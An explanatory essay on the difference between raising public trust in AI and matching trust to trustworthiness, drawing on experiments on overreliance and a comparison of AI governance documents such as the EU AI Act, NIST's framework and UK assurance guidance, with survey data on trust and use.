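# Raising Public Trust in AI or Making Trust Match Trustworthiness: The Two Aims in AI Governance Documents

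## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system in matters where it could let them down. Psychologists study where this willingness comes from, and philosophers argue about when people ought to have it. Legislators, governments and companies now say that their rules for AI exist to build trust, which can mean getting people to trust AI more, or getting people to trust each system only as far as it deserves.

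Suppose a doctor reads X-rays with software that marks suspected fractures. The software's *trustworthiness* is a property of the system itself. It is trustworthy if it can and will do what people trust it to do, which here means finding broken bones and leaving sound ones unmarked. The doctor's own estimate of how good it is, drawn from the sales material and a colleague's complaints, is its *perceived trustworthiness*, and it may be wrong. Her *trust* is an attitude. She accepts being vulnerable to what the software does, including the risk that it misses a patient's broken wrist, in the expectation that it will do what she hopes. *Reliance* is what she does, whatever her attitude, such as whether she acts on the output or orders a second scan.

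Vulnerability belongs in the definition of trust because people need trust only under uncertainty. Bareis (2024) notes in *The trustification of AI* that users with perfect knowledge of a technology and full control over it would not need to trust it.

### Trust without use, and use without trust

Psychologists usually describe a causal chain in which a system's characteristics shape how people see it, their perceptions shape whether they trust it, and their trust shapes what they do. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, trace this account to a 1995 model of trust within organisations and review evidence that each step only loosely determines the next. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate, but they cannot determine how people see it. People form impressions from limited cues, and they differ even in their estimates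 of measurable properties such as accuracy. Studies disagree on whether people trust a system more when they can see how it reaches its output.

People's attitudes towards a system do not always match their behaviour. Some people report that they trust a system but do not use it, which Everett and colleagues attribute to anxiety about new technology or a sense that using it is risky. Fewer studies have examined people who distrust an adviser but follow it anyway.

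*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested how people respond to advice about everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. The study showed 189 people in the United Kingdom short passages of advice, all written by an OpenAI model but attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy too when the advice was unselfish. However, the name of the adviser made no detectable difference to their own judgments about the dilemmas. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice.

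A sample of 189 could miss a small difference, but a second experiment, with 490 people, tested the idea more severely. Some participants first used a chatbot that the researchers had told to give useless advice. For example, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants for dealing with teammates who weren't doing their share of the work. Participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, against +38 for a sensible version. Both groups then saw the same reasonable-sounding paragraph about a dilemma, and the researchers found no sign that the bad chatbot swayed people less. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a larger study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, similarly found that participants trusted human advisers more but still shifted their judgments towards the AI's advice.

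Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so these experiments cannot show whether following the advice was a mistake. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used reasoning questions with correct answers. Students discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. For one group of 37, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions, and the students saw the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, it disagreed with the students again and persuaded 61% of them, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching. Afterwards, the same group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. However, each student had felt especially unsure about the fifth question. On the fourth, where students had started out confident, the assistant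 persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with. The students' reliance on the assistant seems to have depended on their own doubt as well as on their opinion of it.

Health workers show the same gap. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional patient cases each, with an AI recommendation that was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They rejected 16% of the correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be a little higher. Participants may also have been more willing to accept recommendations because no real patients were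 at risk.

People sometimes rely on things they distrust. They may have no choice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, or their reasons for using a source may have little to do with its quality. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often because asking it was easy and private. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but admitted to using it too much because nobody was there to judge.

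Trust is still somewhat related to behaviour, though estimates of how strongly vary. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation between trusting a system and depending on it was quite low. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425), so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how often people followed the AI. But it also reports negative correlations within its experimental groups, so the overall figure may be due in large part to differences between the groups.

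A government cannot infer people's behaviour from a survey of their attitudes, or their attitudes from figures on use. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, warns researchers who measure only behaviour not to infer that people trust the system. Everett and colleagues similarly warn policymakers not to treat the spread of AI as public acceptance.

### Trust in whom, and to do what

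Philosophers commonly treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do x. Leaving out the x causes confusion even with a single tool. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, a survey of 56 clinicians who used fracture-detection software, found that 54 felt more confident in their diagnosis when the software marked a fracture. Only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it marked nothing, and 21 said they did not. The difference may be sensible, because a doctor can look again at a spot the software has marked but has no particular spot to check when it marks nothing.

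National and global surveys often ask about "AI" as a whole, but Everett and colleagues write that the better question is "Trust which AI to do what?" In one survey they cite, of 48,340 people, almost half were willing to trust AI in general, but trust was higher for AI in health care than for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) or AI for managing staff.

The x can also involve motives. Most people would want an adviser to be honest as well as competent, and Everett and colleagues accordingly separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Autonomous weapons might prove more efficient than soldiers, for example, yet people strongly distrust them, largely because they regard them as less moral. (Some philosophers hold that a machine has no motives to trust, and that people can only rely on it.)

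B can be an organization as well as the software. The doctor cannot inspect the images the developer used to train the system, so she trusts the developer to have reported the test results honestly. She also trusts the hospital to have checked that the tool works on its own patients, and the regulator to have kept bad products off the market. Any one of them may deserve her trust while another does not. She might think well of the software but distrust what the developer does with her patients' scans.

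Bareis argues that users cannot realistically monitor this network of engineers, companies and platforms, and must depend on public institutions to guarantee it. But users must then trust the regulator too, and they can also misjudge it. Bareis gives the example of the drafting of the European Union's AI Act, during which industry lobbyists had by far the most meetings with the European Commission. Someone who learns of this may reasonably trust the rules less without having learned anything new about the X-ray software.

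### Four combinations and two aims

A system may or may not be trustworthy, and a person may or may not trust it. For the doctor this gives four combinations.

| | She trusts the tool | She does not trust the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is trustworthy | She benefits from its accuracy | She goes without useful help |
| The tool is untrustworthy | She takes on its mistakes | She avoids its mistakes |

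The table simplifies, since trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees. Trust is *calibrated* when the two levels match, whatever the cause. It is *warranted* only when the system's trustworthiness has brought it about, which is a stricter condition. A doctor who trusts a good tool because it has an attractive screen would not meet it. "Does not trust" also covers both a doctor who has never heard of the tool and one who has watched it fail. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) finds merit in treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions for this sort of reason.

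Trustworthiness describes how a tool performs over many cases, but people rely on it one case at a time. *Overreliance* means following a tool when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Even an excellent tool is sometimes wrong, and a doctor who follows it in such a case is overrelying on it.

Clinicians can rely on AI too much or too little. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners using software for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. They disregarded correct indications from the AI in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 10 that described overreliance on AI or related biases, and others in which clinicians dismissed its alerts. In some of the studies, trust collapsed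 after clinicians saw an error, although the system was performing within its expected range. The number of studies that report a mistake is weak evidence of how common it is in practice.

A policy of *raising trust* aims to get people to trust AI more. A policy of *matching trust to trustworthiness* aims to get people to trust AI where it deserves trust and distrust it where it does not. The first aim has some merit. Bareis observes that distrust leads people to reject applications and providers to lose their investment, while trust frees effort that would otherwise go into keeping control. Everett and colleagues accept that society will get the benefits of AI only if people trust it, but they favor the second aim because misplaced trust does harm. They hold that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it. Bareis also sees a use for distrust, since citizens who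 voice it can draw attention to badly made systems and to regulators under an industry's influence.

When doctors undertrust a trustworthy tool, both aims support persuading them to trust it more. When doctors trust an untrustworthy tool, the aims conflict. Someone who wants to raise trust has reason to keep the doctors' confidence high, while someone who wants trust to match trustworthiness has reason to warn them against using the tool until the developer fixes it. Neither aim settles whether people should hand a task to AI at all. For example, Everett and colleagues describe an AI that teaches and grades as well as a human teacher, but that a school might still have reasons not to want.

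The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues illustrates how much can depend on the choice. Clinicians made the right call, accepting good advice or rejecting bad, in 942 of 1,428 decisions (66%). If a campaign had raised their trust until they accepted all the advice, they would have been right 48% of the time, because that is how often the AI was right. If the AI had instead been right 95% of the time, and the clinicians had still accepted 84% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice, they would have made the right call in about 82% of cases. The same campaign would then have raised that figure to 95%. On these assumptions, the campaign would improve decisions only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. This estimate is crude because it treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that people would treat a good tool as they had treated a poor one, which they probably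 would not. Even so, judging whether such a campaign would help or harm patients requires knowing how accurate the tool is.

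## What AI governance documents say about trust

By 2022, governments, companies and research bodies had published around a hundred sets of AI principles, many in the hope of producing trust. Few stated whether the aim was for people to trust AI more or to trust each system as much as it deserves. Readers can often work out the aim from whether trust is presented as the goal or as an expected result of good rules, and from whose trust is wanted, such as that of the public, customers or doctors. Other clues are whether any provisions would make people trust a bad system less, and whether there are plans to check how people feel about AI or how well the systems perform.

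### A hundred guidelines

*Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) reviews roughly 100 guidelines, frameworks and white papers, drawn from five earlier reviews and supplemented with newer texts. Most of those that discuss trust treat it as good and a lack of it as a problem to overcome. They refer to building, fostering, promoting and increasing trust. Going by Reinhardt's references, eleven documents use "built", six "fostered" and four "increased". Only about six warn against trusting too much, in phrases such as "blind" or "excessive" trust.

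Verbs such as "earn" and "increase" do not settle which aim a document has. A company that hopes to earn trust may be promising a better product, while an advertising campaign could be enough to increase it. Some documents also contain both aims. The two that Reinhardt cites for the idea that there is an appropriate or correct level of trust are also among the four that call for increasing it.

Most of the documents value trust as a means to something else. Australia's ethics framework, for example, lists what AI could do for well-being, the economy and the environment, then says that citizens will need to trust AI applications if the country is to get these benefits. (Whether trust does lead to use and benefit is a separate question.) Reinhardt agrees that trust is only a means, but objects that the documents overlook its dangers. These dangers follow from the documents' own reasoning. If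 trust matters because it brings people the benefits of AI, then trust in a system that has no benefits, or does harm, is worth nothing. The argument supports raising trust in general only if most of the systems that people would start to use are good.

These documents mostly leave out the person who does the trusting. They treat trust as something that developers and governments can create by themselves and that nobody will later withdraw. Reinhardt points out that being trustworthy is not enough, because the other person must still decide to trust. People are also entitled to refuse, and nobody should lure them into trusting, even for their own good. For example, a friendly voice makes a virtual assistant easier to trust but is no evidence that the assistant deserves it.

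The guidelines also differ on whose trust matters. Those from companies and business associations mostly discuss customers and users, while others mostly discuss the public or society as a whole. Employees come up only occasionally. What people are asked to trust also varies, and may be a robot, an AI system or the people who design it. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list that AI researchers drew up in 2017, refer to trust among researchers.

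Reinhardt found no agreement on what makes AI trustworthy. Transparency comes up often, alongside safety, privacy, fairness, human oversight, accountability and even economic growth, but no principle appears in every document. "Trustworthy" may therefore come to mean only that a system has every good quality. Some of these qualities conflict, as transparency and privacy do when they concern the same information. Without a ranking, developers can choose the principles that suit them, and users cannot tell which ones a "trustworthy" system meets. This is a serious problem for the aim of matching trust to trustworthiness, which requires an agreed definition of trustworthiness.

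Reinhardt's sample leans towards texts in English and other Latin-script languages, and it ends in 2022, before chatbots came into general use. Since then, the European Union and South Korea have passed AI laws, and other governments have issued new guidance.

### From trustworthy AI to the uptake of AI

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that advised the European Commission, did much to popularize the phrase "trustworthy AI". Their stated aim is to promote AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and they treat each property as necessary but not sufficient. They also set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety and accountability. In the guidelines, trust in AI concerns the people and organizations around a system as well as the technology.

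A system could meet all of these requirements without anyone trusting it. Improving AI is therefore different from both raising trust and making trust match trustworthiness. If people's attitudes stay the same, improving a system that they trust too much brings their trust closer to what the system deserves, while improving one that they unreasonably fear widens the gap. But many governance documents assume that trust will rise once the systems are better.

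The Guidelines include a list of questions for developers. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes one about whether developers can tell if their system makes an unacceptable number of inaccurate predictions. Another is about whether they have guarded against users' overconfidence in the system, so the experts wanted to reduce some trust. After a trial with outside organizations, the group issued a final version of the list in July 2020, which the European Commission describes as a checklist for self-assessment. The questions mostly concern the system rather than public opinion, but developers answer them about their own systems.

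A year after the Guidelines, the European Commission put more weight on getting people to use AI. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which has "excellence and trust" in its subtitle, describes trustworthiness as a prerequisite for the uptake of digital technology. In passages that Laux and colleagues quote, the Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding AI back and proposed an "ecosystem of trust" to give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications. It also considered it essential that hospitals, transport and other public services start using AI products quickly.

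The White Paper comes closest of the EU's main texts to a policy of raising trust. But the European Commission gave it a "twin objective" of promoting uptake and addressing the risks of some uses, and proposed to win citizens' confidence through regulation. The Commission also wrote that people "should be able to trust" digital technology. This is a weaker demand than saying they should trust it, because people can reasonably trust a technology only if it is good enough.

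### The AI Act and its official descriptions

The law that followed, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake" of trustworthy, human-centered AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights from harm by AI. The article does not mention trust in AI. Read literally, it favors more use of trustworthy systems, which is compatible with people distrusting the rest.

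The EU AI Act discusses trust mainly in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which legislators explain their reasons. Recital 6 gives "the need to build trust" as one reason for developing AI in line with the Union's values. According to recital 165, uptake of trustworthy AI may increase if developers of lower-risk systems voluntarily meet the law's stricter requirements. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (Ho and Caals, 2024) counts more than 20 uses of "trust", "trustworthy" and related words in the law.

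Officials who describe the Act to the public make trust more central than Article 1 does. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, says on its website that the 2021 package of proposals "aims to improve trust in artificial intelligence". The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers to common questions, gives a lack of trust among public authorities, businesses and citizens as a reason AI might spread more slowly. Someone who knew the Act only from these pages could easily conclude that it exists to make people trust AI more.

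Some of the Act's provisions would probably lower trust among people who trust too much. Providers of some chatbots and makers of deepfakes must disclose that the conversation or content is artificial. The European Commission says this is meant to "foster trust", but the immediate effect of telling viewers that a convincing video is fake should be to lower their trust in that video. Labels might still raise trust in unlabeled material, or in online media generally, if people believed that most fakes carried a label. The Act also has a rule on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself.

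On its page, the Commission warns that a face recognition system that is right 99% of the time may seem good but is risky if its mistakes throw suspicion on innocent people. It adds that even an error rate of 0.1% matters in a busy place such as a train station. At that rate, a system that scanned 100,000 passengers would get about 100 of them wrong.

The law's main measure of success is how systems and companies perform. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must assess whether it meets requirements on accuracy, data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight, but the assessment does not cover public opinion.

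### Trustworthy or acceptably risky

Laux and colleagues studied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act and concluded that it equates being trustworthy with having acceptable risks. The proposal bans AI whose risks are unacceptable and requires that the risks remaining in a high-risk system be acceptable. In most cases the developers make this judgment. Citizens, whose trust the Commission hoped to gain, may see the risks quite differently. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors of AI but none for the people about whom an AI system makes decisions. (The final law gives them some rights. For example, they can ask for an explanation of certain decisions.)

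The equation matters because a system either passes or fails the assessment, whereas trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system that barely passes can go on sale under the same law for trustworthy AI as an excellent one. If people trusted both equally, they would trust the weaker one too much or the better one too little. Trustworthiness can also change after a sale. Laux and colleagues argue that it depends on continuing checks and accountability, and that it makes little sense to label a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market. The law does require providers to report serious incidents after that point, and to repeat the assessment if they change a system substantially.

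Laux and colleagues partly accept the Commission's strategy. Because nobody can create trust on command, they regard signs of trustworthiness as the most promising way to gain it at the start. But they doubt that the signs will work on everyone, and they note that groups that have suffered discrimination may have good reason to distrust the signs.

Ho and Caals read the Act more favorably. They accept that a person can trust an untrustworthy system, but argue that the Act should be judged as a whole, as an arrangement in which regulators, providers and users share the work of finding out what deserves trust. Its requirements serve as proxies for trustworthiness, so a doctor who cannot examine how a developer trained its X-ray software can rely on the software having met them. They concede that the usual proxies are inadequate for systems still on trial, whether in real-world tests or in "regulatory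 sandboxes", where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

The disagreement is about how closely the proxies follow the real quality of systems. If they follow it closely, people who rely on them will trust systems roughly the right amount without having to study each product. But those people will be misled if developers can meet the requirements with mediocre systems. The wording of the law does not show which will happen, and evidence from its high-risk assessments will arrive later than the legislators first planned.

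### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its first recital repeats the aim of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, and Article 1 still states that purpose in a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postpones the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A major reason is that European standards bodies were late with the detailed technical standards that companies need, which the Commission had wanted by August 2025. Until those duties take effect, anyone who trusts a high-risk system because the AI Act covers it may be relying on checks that have not yet begun.

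The amendment also weakens a duty that directly concerns users. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular, and they ask governments to help with training. They still call literacy crucial to informed decisions about AI. Few other parts of the law do as much to help people judge when to trust a system, so the change makes it a little harder to match trust to trustworthiness, while the aim of promoting uptake is unchanged.

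The legislators maintain that these changes do not reduce the level of protection. In one area they increased it, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban includes systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

### Other governments and the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Like the Commission, its members expect adoption of AI to depend on its trustworthiness. But they also want developers to help people understand what AI systems can and cannot do. Someone who learned that a chatbot invents sources would probably trust it less, so the Recommendation contains elements of both aims.

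The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework focuses mainly on the trustworthiness of AI systems. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, privacy and fairness, and recommends that organizations measure them and document the limits of a system's knowledge. NIST expects better risk management to lead to public trust.

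An earlier NIST draft, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen, proposes that a user's trust depends on how good she thinks the system's accuracy, security and other characteristics are, and on whether that seems good enough for the task. A person might accept mistakes from software that picks songs but not from software that diagnoses disease. The draft describes how trust arises but does not recommend how much trust users should have. A designer could use this description to help people see a system accurately, or to make them think better of a system without improving it.

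The word "trustworthiness" makes the two NIST documents easy to confuse. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers use the word for a real property of a system and others for a person's perception of that property. A policy of "improving trustworthiness" could therefore mean fixing the software or changing what people think of it.

The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, concerns the public's trust in the government's own use of AI and pairs that trust with faster adoption. For AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety, its performance safeguards require agencies to test the system before use, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. Agencies must stop using a system that does not meet these minimum practices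 unless a senior official grants a waiver. So the memorandum's stated aim is to raise trust, and one of its means is to remove systems that do not deserve it.

British officials have come closest to adopting the aim of matching trust to trustworthiness. Their guidance on assurance, which means tests, audits and other ways of showing others that a system is trustworthy, uses the term "justified trust". The government's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024) separates whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust, and calls for reliable evidence to connect the two. Evidence that a system is untrustworthy should then lower trust in it. However, the government also sees assurance as a growing industry and a way to encourage adoption. A company that sells assurance to developers may earn more from favourable findings than from unfavourable ones.

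The full title of South Korea's main AI law, which took effect in January 2026, includes both the development of AI and the establishment of trust. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on AI with a high impact on people. For high-impact systems, they must also manage risks and arrange human supervision. As in Europe, the title refers to trust, but many of the duties concern the systems themselves and honest disclosure.

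India's government made trust the first of seven principles in its *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), arguing that innovation and adoption would stagnate without it. Another principle is that users should be able to understand AI, which could help them notice a poor system. However, the guidelines rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

### Two companies

Companies want trust partly because people who trust a product are more likely to buy it. IBM's *Principles for Trust and Transparency*, published in 2018, include a promise that clients' data belongs to the clients, so they are partly about trust in IBM as a business partner. Reinhardt quotes IBM's statement that "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". IBM uses what sounds like a warning against misplaced trust to argue for adding explanations to AI so that people will trust it, although a convincing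 explanation can still be wrong.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) sets requirements for the company's own engineers. When a system helps people make decisions, the engineers must design it so that those people can interpret its behavior and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. This requirement pursues the aim of matching trust to trustworthiness more directly than anything in IBM's principles. It also applies more narrowly, to a particular person using a particular system.

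### The documents compared

The table gives a reading of each text's main tendency. Several could reasonably go in a neighboring category.

| Document | Role of trust | Whose trust, and in what | Provision against misplaced trust | What its authors want checked | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Expected result of better AI | Society's, in AI and the people behind it | Question about users' overconfidence | Systems, by their developers | Better systems, some matching |
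| EU White Paper (2020) | Means to uptake | Citizens', in AI applications | Proposed rules for risky uses | Nothing yet; it sets out policy options | Mainly raising |
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Expected result; the purpose is uptake of trustworthy AI | Authorities', businesses' and citizens', in AI | Labels; rule on automation bias | Systems and providers | Both |
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Means to adoption | Society's, in AI | Information about limits | Systems, throughout their use | Both |
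| NIST framework (2023) | Expected result of managing risk | The public's, in AI systems | Documentation of limits | Systems' performance | Better systems |
| NIST draft (2021) | Subject of study | Users', in a particular system | None | Users' perceptions | Neither |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Goal, with faster use | The public's, in government AI | Training; end to non-compliant uses | Systems and agencies | Both |
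| UK assurance guidance (2024) | Goal, if evidence justifies it | Buyers', users' and the public's, in AI | Evidence that can count against a system | Systems and organizations | Mainly matching |
| South Korea's AI law (in force 2026) | Goal, in the title | Users' and the public's, in AI | Notices and labels | Companies' compliance | Both |
| India's guidelines (2025) | Basis for adoption | The public's, in AI | Understandable systems | Mostly voluntary measures | Mainly raising |
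| IBM's principles (2018) | Goal, in the title | Clients', in IBM and its AI | Explanations | No outside check | Mainly raising |
| Microsoft's standard (2022) | Secondary to engineering rules | Decision-makers', in a system | Design against overreliance | Systems, by Microsoft | Matching, for individual users |

Many of these documents assume that better systems lead to more trust and that more trust leads to more use. As long as that holds, they don't need to choose between raising trust and making it match trustworthiness, which may be why so few do. They offer less guidance for cases where the public already trusts a kind of AI more than it deserves.

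The two aims also tend to apply to different people. Provisions against misplaced trust mostly concern people using a particular system, such as an official reading a risk score or a viewer watching a deepfake. In passages about the public and AI in general, trust is nearly always something to build, though Britain's guidance is a partial exception. A government could comply with the wording of most of these documents by training its staff to doubt a system's output while telling citizens to have confidence in AI.

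Angel's *The Legal Life of Trust* questions whether the AI system is the right thing to trust. It argues that lawyers writing about privacy and online platforms used to discuss trust in companies, which have legal duties and can answer for what they do, but that policymakers who promote "trustworthy AI" have shifted the focus to trust in the product. Angel objects that this treats vulnerability as only the risk of a technical error and ignores the power that AI companies have over markets and politics. The criticism applies more to the AI Act's vocabulary than to its contents, since many of the law's duties fall on companies, which must manage quality, keep records and take corrective action when a system proves unsafe. It is a stronger criticism of policies that consist mainly of testing models.

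Reinhardt suggests that people may need "institutionalized" distrust, such as binding standards and compulsory audits, more than a feeling of trust. Democracies already have checks and balances because officials can't be assumed to behave well. On this view, the most useful parts of the AI Act are those based on suspicion of providers, and they would be worth having even if public trust in AI never rose.

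## Whether more trust leads to more use and more benefit

Many governance documents argue that rules make AI systems trustworthy, that people notice this and begin to trust the systems, that people who trust the systems use them, and that using them benefits people.

Each step from rules to benefit depends on a condition. Rules make AI trustworthy only if legislators choose the right requirements and companies meet them. People notice the change only if they can tell which systems meet the rules. Trust leads to use only if distrust, rather than price or lack of need, was keeping people from using the product. Use leads to benefit only if the system works well and people ignore it when it is wrong.

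A government can also try to raise trust in AI through a publicity campaign, without making rules that improve AI. If the campaign works, people may use AI more. Figures on trust and use would look the same as if rules had improved AI, and only the benefits would differ.

Much of the evidence on these links comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the survey from which Everett and colleagues took their figures on trust in different kinds of AI. University of Melbourne researchers questioned 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,000 in each of 47 countries. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for the survey, but the university team ran it independently.

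Most respondents did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI. Trust was much higher among people who thought existing safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI. These beliefs predicted trust better than anything else the researchers tested, including the benefits people expected from AI. But a government might strengthen people's belief in the safeguards by advertising the laws it already has, without changing them.

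### From trust to use

Gillespie and colleagues asked each person how willing they were to trust either AI in general or one of three kinds of AI, assigned at random. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. When asked how often they intentionally used AI tools, 66% said at least every few months, and 38% said at least weekly.

So at least 20% of respondents used AI without being willing to trust it. That minimum assumes that everyone willing to trust AI also used it, and the true share is probably higher because some people who trust AI have no use for it. Only 44% of people asked about generative AI, the kind that employees use most, were willing to trust it, so unfamiliar kinds of AI do not explain the gap between use and trust.

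People who trusted AI more used it more often. The correlation was 0.48, so trust accounted for about 23% of the variation in use. This is fairly strong for a survey, but it does not show that trust came first. People may come to trust a tool because they have used it and found it helpful. Younger people, people with high incomes and people with AI training also tended to trust AI and to use it, so some of the correlation may come from differences in age, income and training.

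The relationship between trust and use nearly disappeared when the researchers looked at several influences on employees at once. AI literacy, which covers people's training and how well they think they understand and can use AI, had the strongest association with how often they used it at work (0.46), followed by support from the employer (0.23). The figure for trust was only 0.05, which probably understates its importance. If people who trust AI are more willing to learn how to use it, an effect that began with trust is counted under literacy. The model also covers only employees whose organizations already use AI, so it leaves out any company whose managers rejected AI because they distrusted it.

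Of the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 58% said this was because AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, while 12% (about 3% of all employees) said they did not trust the tools. In some rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15% to 20% of non-users cited distrust. Some of those who called AI unhelpful may have been underrating it, particularly as AI tools have improved greatly since the survey. But a general message that AI is safe would not teach them what the tools can do for them.

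For 17 of the countries, the researchers could compare their results with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| People who see AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| People worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work, even rarely | 54% | 67% |
| Employees whose organization uses AI | 34% | 71% |

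Use rose while trust fell, which is evidence against the claim in India's guidelines that adoption will stagnate without trust. Trust may still matter, because ChatGPT and its rivals made AI cheap and easy to use, and people might have taken it up even faster if they had trusted it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people trusted AI less because they had used it and seen it make things up. If so, the fall may have brought their trust closer to what the systems deserved, although it would count as a failure under a policy of raising trust.

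Comparisons between countries give the adoption argument mixed support. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, plots the Melbourne figures for trust in AI at work against those for use at work. India and Nigeria are highest on both, and several European countries are low on both. In the wider survey, however, Finland had the lowest trust of all 47 countries, at 25%, yet 55% of Finns used AI at least every few months. In Hungary, where just over half of people were willing to trust AI, 50% used it that often.

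The samples may also exaggerate the pattern. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people, as the Melbourne survey did in Nigeria. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. But AI Index data covering whole populations show that people in richer countries use AI more, the reverse of what the Melbourne survey found. If the population data are right, the countries whose respondents trust AI most are not generally the ones that use it most.

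### From use to benefit

Most of the survey's evidence on benefits is people's own opinions. Among employees in organizations that use AI, 67% told Gillespie and colleagues that it had made work more efficient, and 9% said less efficient. Smaller majorities reported better access to accurate information and better work. Slightly more people reported an increase in time spent on repetitive tasks (39%) than a reduction (36%), though relief from such tasks is one of the main things people expect from AI.

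Employees who trusted AI more also reported more benefits from it. The benefits may have led them to trust it, but trust may also have led them to credit AI for work that went well. A survey cannot separate these explanations without an independent measure of the work.

Many people also use AI in ways that could cancel the benefits. Two-thirds of employees (66%) had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Some had done so only rarely, but 42% did it at least sometimes. More than half (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The real numbers may be higher, since people tend to underreport bad habits even in anonymous surveys.

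In a second model, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to evaluate its output critically or consider its limitations (−0.24). That association is about five times as strong as the one between trust and frequency of use in the first model. If both associations are causal, a campaign that raised employees' trust would lead them to use AI slightly more often and check its output a good deal less.

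Checking less can be reasonable, since someone who verified every correction from a good spelling checker would waste a lot of time. The effect depends on how often the system is right, as it did for the clinicians Choudhury and colleagues tested, and a survey of opinions does not measure that. Gillespie and colleagues regard trust as important for adoption, but they advise employers not to foster uncritical trust and to help staff match their trust to how reliable the technology is.

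### What an average trust score leaves out

Newer polls often ask how people feel about AI, and their results depend heavily on the question. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a survey of 37 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 37%, and another 41% felt both equally, which leaves rather few who were mainly excited.

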